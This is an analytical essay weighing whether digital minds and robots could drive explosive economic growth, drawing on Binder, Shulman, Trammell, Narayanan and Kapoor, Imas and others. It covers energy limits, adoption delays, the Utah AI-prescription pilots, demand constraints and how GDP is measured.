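Binder's calculation allows for both. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore, electricity and machining. Binder uses the 2017 tables for 402 American industries to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into further expansion. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months, close to the 45 percent case in the table.

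Unlike China's or America's, such an economy would build few homes, shops or hospitals, and most of its output would be machinery, materials, energy and factories. Binder measures physical quantities, and because prices would fall steeply, an annual doubling could mean official GDP growth of much less than 100 percent.

The calculation also partly answers the objection about prototypes. Binder's economy makes only things that American industry already made in 2017, apart from the robots and the computers that control them. Developing robots good enough for all that work would still involve plenty of failed prototypes, but once the robots worked, output could grow for years without another invention.

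### Doubling times in nature and in engineering

Shulman thinks machines could eventually double in number in much less than a year, citing living things as evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, and that fruit flies, which have bodies and tiny nervous systems, can increase a hundredfold within weeks. Forethought adds that rats can double in about six weeks.

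Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to grow and reproduce. Human populations grow by about 4 percent a year at best. Shulman accepts the pattern but attributes much of it to food and learning. Wild animals use energy looking for food, whereas farmers with unlimited feed can raise a huge chicken in six weeks. People also need years of education, which copies of a trained AI can skip.

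The chicken is a weaker example than it seems, because its fast growth depends on feed delivered by farms, mills and lorries, none of which double in six weeks. Bacteria in a laboratory likewise receive their nutrients ready to use. An industrial economy has to dig up its own raw materials and turn them into thousands of different products, many of which are needed to make one another. The biological examples prove that physics allows fast replication, but they provide little evidence that chip plants and steel mills could replicate that fast.

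JS Denain and Anson Ho reach much the same conclusion in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They observe that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They find it plausible that AI could rapidly improve itself, but doubt anyone has shown that nanotechnology would follow within a year or two. They propose choosing one technology, specifying what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. They can think of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's study of energy.

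In that study, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), growth is limited by the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If all output went into expansion and factories ran at emergency rates, an automated economy with today's energy sources could double in about seven months. If it replaced fossil fuels with today's solar panels, doubling would take about 17 months, because the panels take so long to produce the energy used to make them.

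Binder then designs a faster system. Ordinary solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their material is there to make them durable. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last a year, so it can be much thinner. A system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days, or about a month with long transport delays.

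The design relies on abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* leaves open whether their production could grow as fast. Doubling in weeks might therefore be possible for energy with future technology, while the estimate of roughly a year relies on methods that industry has already used.

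### Energy, land and minerals

Shulman uses an energy budget to estimate how far growth could go before resources ran short. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times what people use. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of it would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain needs 20 watts and a body about 100, so if machines were as efficient as living things, each person's share could power 50,000 digital minds or 10,000 human-sized robots. Today's hardware is far less efficient. The chip Shulman compares to a brain draws about 700 watts, so the same share would power about 1,400 digital minds instead of 50,000.

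A million watts for each of 8 billion people is about 440 times present energy use. If energy use grew by 10 percent a year, as in Fukuyama's example, it would reach that level in 64 years. At 30 percent it would take 23 years, and with annual doubling about nine. Fukuyama is right that such growth could not last, but at 10 percent the limit would arrive late in this century rather than "soon".

Other limits would apply earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold, which would allow 17 or 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year even if nobody used land more efficiently. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, less than the 8,000 in Shulman's budget, so some panels would have to float on the oceans. The panels on land alone would need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the world's known resources.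 Panels supplying 1,000 terawatts, about 55 times present energy use, would need slightly less copper than the known reserves but more tin. At around 100 terawatts, demand for iodine and caesium would exceed reserves, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

Shulman regards waste heat as the hardest limit to escape on Earth. Nuclear reactors supplying 8,000 terawatts would release about 16 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less heat, because land and sea already absorb most of the sunlight that falls on them. Shulman expects that energy-intensive industries might eventually move into space.

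A scarce resource can slow growth long before it runs out. Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy with a fixed resource, such as land, that accounts for 5 percent of income. Growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. With progress of 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth but about ten times the recent American rate.

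This result again assumes an elasticity of 1, here between land and everything else. If other inputs were poorer substitutes for land, landowners' share of income would keep rising and land would eventually stop growth. A resource share below 5 percent shows only that resources are not holding the economy back much today. Binder finds that even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow expansion at first, because mining is just 1 percent of American output. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, which would force a switch to other fuels or to electricity.

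### How far industry is from these rates

The number of robots is growing much more slowly than any of these forecasts require. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), and the number in operation rose by 9 percent to 5 million. At that rate it doubles every eight years. Manufacturers have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, so they would need about six doublings to have one per worker. That would take 48 years at the present pace, or six years if the number doubled annually. Most of today's robots also do only a few fixed tasks, and humanoid robots still have to match people's dexterity and productivity, The Robot Report notes.

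Slow growth in robot numbers is weak evidence about a world with digital minds. Binder and Shulman both argue that robots have lacked good control more than good hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. The industry is also small, so it could grow a lot before straining the economy. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, less than a quarter of the chipmaker TSMC's revenue in 2022.

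Computing power is growing much faster. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If software were as efficient as the brain, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million digital researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The growth comes partly from better chips and partly from rising spending, which started from a low level.

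Chip plants are slow to repay their cost. Shulman reports that TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. That is about 70 cents of annual revenue per dollar of plant and equipment, before paying for staff, materials and electricity. Its most advanced production lines also depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, which would have to expand first. Shulman replies that buyers would pay far higher prices for chips that do the work of professionals, so chipmakers could afford to build plants quickly. High prices would attract investment but would not by themselves shorten the time needed to build ASML's machines.

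Energy supply has the furthest to go. World energy use has grown about tenfold in the past hundred years, doubling roughly every 30 years. Binder simulated a build-out in which capable AI arrives today, when there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In the simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, which is growth of 19 percent a year at first and then 41 percent. Robot production rises from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions of units a year within several years.

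People could provide much of the labour in the meantime. Forethought imagines manual workers with cameras and earpieces who receive constant instructions from AI. It guesses that this could double each worker's output, that better-run firms could triple output, and that former office workers could double the manual workforce, for a combined gain of about tenfold. Multiplying the three figures is optimistic, because the best firms also have better equipment and products, which advice cannot supply, and twice as many workers would need more tools. But even a threefold gain over ten years would add nearly 12 percent a year to the growth of physical output.

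Binder's schedule assumes that a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. In practice, thousands of companies would have to find customers, get permits and decide to build, and some would wait to see whether the first robot factories made money.

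## Adoption, regulation and consumer demand

A project with a proven design and all the materials it needs can still stall, because somebody has to pay for it, permit it and tolerate the disruption. Fukuyama chose the city water system as his example after an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that superhuman AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Many people in those cities have reasons to object to the work and the power to stop it.

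Digital minds would weaken some of these objections more than others. Residents dislike higher bills, but robots that dig trenches cheaply could keep bills down. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes, but faster growth would bring in more revenue at the same tax rates. Better planning could shorten the months of roadworks that business owners fear. The water workers' union is harder to satisfy. If automation would save the city $100 million and cost the workers $30 million, a payment of $50 million would leave both sides better off. But the workers would have to trust future mayors to keep paying it, and even a clever plan can't bind those mayors. The gangs that resell water are armed and stand to lose their whole business.

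The example is good evidence that knowledge can go unused for decades in particular places. It is weaker evidence about world growth, because rich cities built water systems even though they too had residents who disliked the bills and shopkeepers who disliked the roadworks. Fukuyama expects AI to bring huge productivity gains, but not explosive growth.

### How long organisations take to change

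Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general argument for expecting delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of its use through society). In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, training the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

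Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". It is therefore relevant to a world with unlimited digital minds, although they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, restates the limits as the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation.

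People who expect AI to be adopted slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. They could learn what worked only through trial and error.

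Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each organisation.

This last obstacle would probably take years at most to overcome if digital minds are plentiful, because copies could learn in every organisation at once. The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because a digital mind, unlike an electric motor, could design the factory that made the best use of it. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects at first would not mean that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

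Shulman told 80,000 Hours that companies run entirely by AI would be faster and cheaper than companies that rely on people for decisions, and would progressively drive these slower organisations out of business. A new AI-run firm would have no old workflows to reform or staff to retrain.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the newcomers win customers. Let s be their share of a market, s₀ their share at the start, and k the factor by which the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows each year. After t years:

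s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × k^t

If AI-run firms start with 1 percent of the market and the ratio of their share to other firms' share doubles every year, they pass half the market in under seven years and 90 percent in about ten. If the ratio grows by 20 percent a year, they take about 25 and 37 years, which is close to the pace of electrification. Both growth rates are illustrative. A large cost advantage makes the ratio grow faster, while licences, long contracts and the need to build new plants slow it. AI-run firms could therefore take over most of the advertising market within a few years, but might take decades to do the same with hospitals.

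Competition also does not always reward the boldest firm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, though a handful of companies is too little evidence to establish that. Their view of human oversight, however, supports Shulman's case. If a firm requires a person to approve every decision an AI makes, they expect the person to start approving decisions without checking them or the firm to lose to a less careful competitor.

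### Safety-critical work

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can badly hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 examples of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores and insurance pricing. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Hospitals have reason to be careful about adopting AI. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. A superhuman AI would probably not make that mistake, but a hospital would still want evidence, because it can't see from the outside which mistakes a new system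 makes.

An experiment in Utah illustrates how a regulator can let such evidence build up. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and the company (2026), the state relaxes its rules for twelve months, only for the services in the company's proposal, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

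- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

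To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and anything stronger than a cream or gel goes to a human clinician.

Some of this delay would remain however intelligent the AI was. Even if none of 600 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1 in 200, because the highest rate consistent with no cases, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no cases. A regulator that wanted the answer could enrol that many within months, so for harms that show up quickly, the main limit is permission rather than time. Testing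 for harms that appear only after ten years would still take at least ten years.

The pilot is also evidence of how fast a willing regulator can move. Earlier in the year, Utah had begun letting AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Within the year, the state had gone from renewals to new prescriptions. Adding 100 more conditions, with 12 weeks of close supervision each, would take 23 years if the state took them up one after another, or 12 weeks if it took them up together.

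### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Slow adoption is the first item on a longer list. Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an AI-driven explosion. They argue that growth of 10 percent or more within 10 to 15 years requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever firms automate.
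3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

A list like this can make double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. Some of the conditions also don't seem strictly necessary. In the models where machines build machines, growth can pass 10 percent without any automation of research. If cyberattacks destroyed an extra 5 percent of all capital every year, a catastrophe by today's standards, growth in such a model would fall by 5 percentage points, say from 45 percent to 40. The same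 losses could wipe out growth in an economy that expanded more slowly.

The second and third conditions concern demand, which most forecasts leave out. The economist Diane Coyle complains in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all economists who study AI ask how much it will raise productivity, but few ask what that productivity will be for.

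### What people want from people

Farming is the standard example of why consumer spending matters. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to fewer than 2 percent today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their higher incomes on other things. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin and colleagues that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices explain the rest.

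Imas expects AI to cause another shift, towards what he calls relational goods, where the person who provides them is part of the value. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, concluded that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to one made with AI.

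A shift in spending toward slow-growing sectors can hold down economic growth even while automated sectors grow quickly, because each sector's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose output grows by 20 percent a year in automated sectors and by 1 percent in human services. If people spend 60 percent of their money on automated goods and the rest on human services, the economy grows by 12.4 percent a year. If the automated share falls to 20 percent, growth falls to 4.8 percent.

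Moll and Imas count "messy jobs" under the same condition. These are jobs, like the radiologist's, that need not disappear when AI can do many of their separate tasks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes this argument from the supply side. When such jobs survive, customers keep paying for human work even if they don't particularly want it. If digital minds are better than any human at cognitive work, this argument applies mainly to jobs that also need manual work, physical presence or legal responsibility.

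Shulman doubts that the taste for human service would last. He told 80,000 Hours that even in childcare, a job people often call safe from machines, a robot could be wittier than the best human nanny. It would draw on experience with millions of other children and could give expert medical care in an emergency. It would never hurt the child or grow lazy when the parents left the room. Parents could even set how closely the child should bond with it, and it could forget anything confidential it overheard.

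Shulman's argument about cost may be stronger than his argument about quality. Round-the-clock care for one child takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time nannies can provide. If incomes are roughly equal, parents have to work about one hour for each hour of care they buy. Shulman thinks few people would spend their days and nights minding someone else's child to get worse care for their own.

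Shulman is persuasive about services that people buy for the result, such as safe childcare, good teaching or a correct diagnosis, but less so about services they buy because a person provides them. People still watch human chess champions, for example, even though computers have long been able to beat them. The cost argument also weakens if AI makes a few owners enormously rich, because they could afford as many human servants as they liked. Imas's evidence has gaps too. A coffee machine is a poor comparison for the nanny in Shulman's example, and bids for art prints are weak evidence of what parents would choose.

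Rival firms cannot directly remove a preference for human workers by charging less, so this delay could last for decades, until a generation that grew up with robot tutors becomes the main group of customers. But the preference would have to cover most spending to keep growth near today's rate. With the growth rates in the example above, people would have to spend nearly 90 percent of their money on human services to hold the whole economy to 3 percent growth.

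### Who would buy the output

If AI takes most jobs, the people who lose their wages may be unable to buy what the machines make. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing. The owners each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items even though its machines could produce 10,000.

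Imas turns this into a simple model in which firms produce only what people will buy. Let C be the consumption that does not depend on income, and m the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Output is then:

Y = C/(1 − m)

If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and workers receive 60 percent of income, then the share of each extra dollar spent across the economy, m, is 0.62. With spending that does not depend on income, C, at 38, output is 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise C, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52. C would have to be about double its original level to keep output at 100.

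This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, he finds that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. He calls that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. But an economy of self-multiplying machines would need to invest half its output for growth of around 45 percent, so the savings that cause the slump in his model could fund that growth.

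Owners would still need a reason to build all those machines. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that as automation raises investment's share of output, the shrinking consumer market could make returns on AI innovation too low to sustain it. But governments could also order weapons, power stations or medical research on almost any scale, and an owner who wants to live longer or settle space would still want far more production.

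Imas himself thinks output is unlikely to fall, because people have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to cosmetic surgery, and voters without wages would demand a share of the gains. He suggests giving everyone a stake in capital through a public investment fund, as Alaska already does. Weak demand could still push growth towards the low end of the forecasts. How long demand stays weak depends mostly on politics, because a government that wanted to send people money could do so within a year or two.

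### Refusal by law

Governments can also keep AI out of whole industries. Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as one of the most serious objections to their case for explosive growth. They think it could prevent such growth, but that this might require lasting coordination among countries worldwide.

Countries would find it hard to maintain a coordinated refusal of AI if the gains from adopting it were large. A country might turn down a technology that raised incomes by 2 percent if it eliminated jobs or seemed unsafe. But refusing one that doubled incomes would leave people with half of what they could have had, while neighbours that accepted it pulled ahead.

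High stakes do not always lead governments to relax regulation, however. Shulman himself mentions that housing in New York and San Francisco is priced at several times its construction cost because local rules ban so much building. These bans have survived for decades, even though the gains from building there are already enormous. Existing residents control the rules, while many of the people who would gain live elsewhere and cannot vote there.

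Shulman replies that other places will build, as China and Dubai already do at great speed, and that more will do so as the rewards grow. Utah shows the same willingness on a small scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy invites companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to name the state rule that "stands in the way" of their product.

How much a few permissive places could affect the world economy depends on their size. The table shows how long they would take to produce half of the world's output if the rest of the world grew by 2 percent a year.

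| Permissive places' share of world output today | Their output grows 30% a year | Their output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 3 years |
| 25% | 4.5 years | 1.6 years |

A single small state growing at 30 percent a year would therefore take nearly two decades to transform the world economy, even without shortages. It would have to import chips, machine tools and minerals, and the governments of a few supplier countries could slow it down by blocking those exports, even if the rest of the world did not join them. They would have much less leverage over an economy the size of the United States or China, so slowing growth for long would require at least the largest economies to agree, and every new government in each of them to keep the agreement.

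Within a country, delays are most likely to last for decades where no competitor can enter. A bank that reorganises slowly can lose its customers to an AI-run bank within a few years. But a city has one water authority, one planning office and one set of courts, and people who dislike them can only vote or move away. These institutions produce a small part of total output, but many other projects depend on them. A slow planning office can hold up every power station that needs a site, though it hardly matters to a software company.

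## What growth figures and forecasts show so far

Slow planning approvals, cautious hospitals and union resistance also delayed earlier technologies, so past growth rates already include the effect of such delays. US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, its 150-year average, after electricity and computers arrived. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as in the 1970s. Growing at 2 percent a year, income per person rose only about 2.7-fold over those fifty years.

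The steady rate is evidence that a technology can transform daily life without speeding up growth. Electricity and computers may still have had large effects. If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without new technologies, and each one may have sustained the rate for a few more decades. AI could do the same and keep growth at 2 percent until 2060.

People who expect rapid change point to a longer historical record. Before the Industrial Revolution the world economy grew by perhaps 0.3 percent a year, and it now grows by about 3 percent. Another tenfold rise would make growth explosive, at 30 percent. However, the ratio depends heavily on the early figure, which historians can estimate only roughly. If pre-industrial growth was 0.1 percent, the rise was thirtyfold, and the same reasoning would give a forecast of 90 percent. A sceptic can fairly say that on either estimate growth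 rose by about 3 percentage points over more than a century, and that it has never risen by the 27 points needed to reach 30 percent. The precedent shows that growth can move to a new level, but it is little help in predicting how large another rise would be.

The long record also suggests a mechanism. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell cites a 1993 study of roughly the past million years, which found that productivity grew twice as fast each time the population doubled. Higher productivity then supported more people. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and digital minds could restore it, because their owners could build more of them as output grew. Trammell calls the ancient data "really sketchy" and thinks modern growth, which comes mostly from new and better kinds of goods, is hard to compare with ancient growth, which mostly meant more people.

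Countries that were catching up with richer ones have grown fastest. In her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Coyle compares growth of 15.4 percent a year, the highest rate in Anthropic's scenarios, with China's pace over a quarter of a century. Her comparison overstates China's record. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, which makes an economy 11 times as large in 25 years, while 15.4 percent would make it 36 times as large. China was also catching up, and some of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

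### The American figures for 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. The government had raised its estimate because of stronger consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out was driving. An annual rate is what one quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so the economy was about 1.1 percent larger than three months earlier. From 1951 to 1973, growth averaged 4.1 percent a year.

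Output per hour of work is a better measure of whether AI is making people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. A new data centre counts as output when builders put it up, even if nobody ever uses it. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth, but if it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing the year after.

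Economists disagree about how much this spending contributed to growth in 2025. *The Lag*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, contrasts two estimates. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth. According to data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, AI-related investment accounted for 39 percent of growth in the first nine months, compared with a peak of 28 percent in the dot-com boom. Imports probably explain much of the gap. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disagrees with Goldman, calling it a myth that AI is not a major contributor to growth.

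Morningstar is more doubtful about productivity. It notes that the recent rise began well before most people used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers had led firms to invest in labour-saving technology. Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and says employment in customer service has barely changed. In February the Congressional Budget Office nonetheless adjusted its baseline for AI productivity gains for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

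### What each view predicts for this stage

Ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with both views. Shulman thinks computers did too few of the economy's tasks to raise growth, so he would expect growth to stay near normal until machines can do most kinds of work, and then to rise quickly.

Trammell offers another reason for delay, which he learned from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Suppose she has to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could write the email faster, but she would have to study and remember its wording before the call, so writing it herself saves time. A model that counts tasks would predict that the AI doubles her output, even though she doesn't use it. Once AI can also handle the call, it takes over both tasks at once. If many jobs are like this, AI's effects on growth will come later than such models predict, and then more suddenly.

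A few more years of 2 percent growth would therefore not refute the rapid-change view, which makes it hard to test. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs. He reasoned that if machines were about to take over most work, several economic measures should already be changing. For example, the share of income that goes to owners of capital should be rising. He found the measures flat and concluded that no singularity was near. Trammell updated the figures, added some of his own and found them just as flat.

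A newer figure is less consistent with the view that little has changed. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reports that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is weak evidence because the share had been drifting down for decades before generative AI, but the decline is in the direction that Nordhaus's test requires.

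Trammell warns that such a test may detect a change only once it is happening. If AI transforms software long before it affects anything else, capital's share of income will rise too late to serve as a warning. He suggests tracing where the money goes for particular goods. Part of the price of a $5 coffee goes to the shop's staff, part to its owners, and part to the suppliers of beans, cups and electricity, who divide their portion in the same way. Using the government's input-output tables, he can trace the whole $5 and calculate how much goes to owners of capital.

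If machines did all the work of producing a good, from mining the raw materials to selling it, owners of capital would receive almost all the income from it. They receive about half the income from semiconductors, a share that has long been stable. Since faster chip production could drive growth elsewhere, that share might rise before a wider boom. But the government publishes the detailed chip data only every five years, too infrequently to catch a sudden change.

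Even people who collect good data can misread the start of a boom. In eighteenth-century France, economists called the Physiocrats drew up the first known input-output tables. Many of them believed that real wealth came from the land and wanted people to leave the cities for the countryside, just before industry took off. Trammell thinks they should have looked at what was happening abroad. He admits he made a similar mistake by checking only American figures, although Japan has automated more in many sectors.

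A decisive test has to take account of what machines can do at the time. If AI and robots could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, yet growth in the largest economies stayed below 4 percent for another ten years, that would be strong evidence against the rapid-change view. Similarly strong evidence against the limited-impact view would be output per hour growing by 5 percent a year for five years without a recession beforehand. Long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, might rise before growth does, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and firms that expect a boom want to borrow. But rates would reflect only what investors believe, and investors might be wrong.

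### What GDP can miss

Measured growth might stay low even if machines changed how everyone lived. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath argues that amazing technology need not raise it. One reason is Baumol's cost disease, in which very cheap goods make up so little of spending that improving them further adds little to measured growth. Coyle cites Nordhaus's finding that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent.

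Trammell thinks the same effect could hold down measured growth even after machines have taken over all work. A new good accounts for little spending at first because it is rare and expensive. Its share of spending grows as the price falls, then shrinks once people have as much as they want. GDP growth therefore depends mostly on goods in the middle of this cycle. If each new generation of goods took time to perfect, growth could look moderate even though all the older goods were nearly free. Trammell thinks this could plausibly last for a while, but he would be surprised if it kept growth near today's rate indefinitely.

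He also doubts that real GDP is a quantity in the usual sense. He imagines an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses would double its output, so with enough horses its GDP could exceed that of any other economy, but its people would still not have what a middle-class American has.

The order of events can also change the growth figure. In an invented example, an economy makes two goods, and the output of each doubles once within two years. In the first year, the people with most of the money prefer good A, which takes 80 percent of spending. In the second year, the money passes to people who prefer good B, which then takes 80 percent. The formula that American statisticians use gives total growth of 200 percent if A doubles first and 33 percent if B does, even though the economy's starting and final states are the same in both cases. Trammell says that any growth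 figure could result from some order of events, unless people's tastes meet very strict conditions.

People may also take part of their gains as free time, which GDP doesn't count. If hourly pay rose by 10 percent a year, someone who started work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much per hour at 35, and could keep the same standard of living while working just over a quarter of the hours. Working less would slow growth while people still did much of the work, but would matter far less once machines did it.

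These problems would probably not hide the kind of boom Binder and Shulman describe, because robots and power stations are easy to count. The problems matter more if AI mainly brings better medicine, entertainment and advice.

### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts differ in what they measure and assume, as well as in how optimistic they are. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 made between 2023 and 2025. The lowest is from Acemoglu, who expects AI to add at most 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. He assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Labour savings of 27 percent on those tasks, multiplied by labour's share of costs, come to about 0.7 percent of output.

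Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assume savings of about the same size. They calculate that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years. They add a percentage point a year for faster innovation. Their forecast differs from Acemoglu's mostly because they assume AI improves 60 percent of the economy, while he assumes it improves 4.6 percent of tasks. In the thought experiment, AI would be available for all cognitive work, so Acemoglu's figure is almost irrelevant to it.

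Epoch AI's GATE model is at the other extreme. Under its default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years. In a discussion of AI in 2040, a speaker at Epoch AI joked that economists would find a projection of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high and AI people would find it insanely low.

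Some institutions publish a cautious central forecast alongside extreme alternatives. Moneywise describes projections from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which AI raises growth in income per person from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, worth about $2,900 a year for each American by 2050. The same chart also shows two singularity scenarios, one good and one bad.

Karger and colleagues asked every group in their survey the same questions. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. In that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5 percent growth, compared with 4.0 percent for forecasters with strong records and 5.3 percent for AI experts. The economists' typical 80 percent range was wide, from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the answers, so the pooled results cannot distinguish people who expect 12 percent growth from people who expect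 30 percent.

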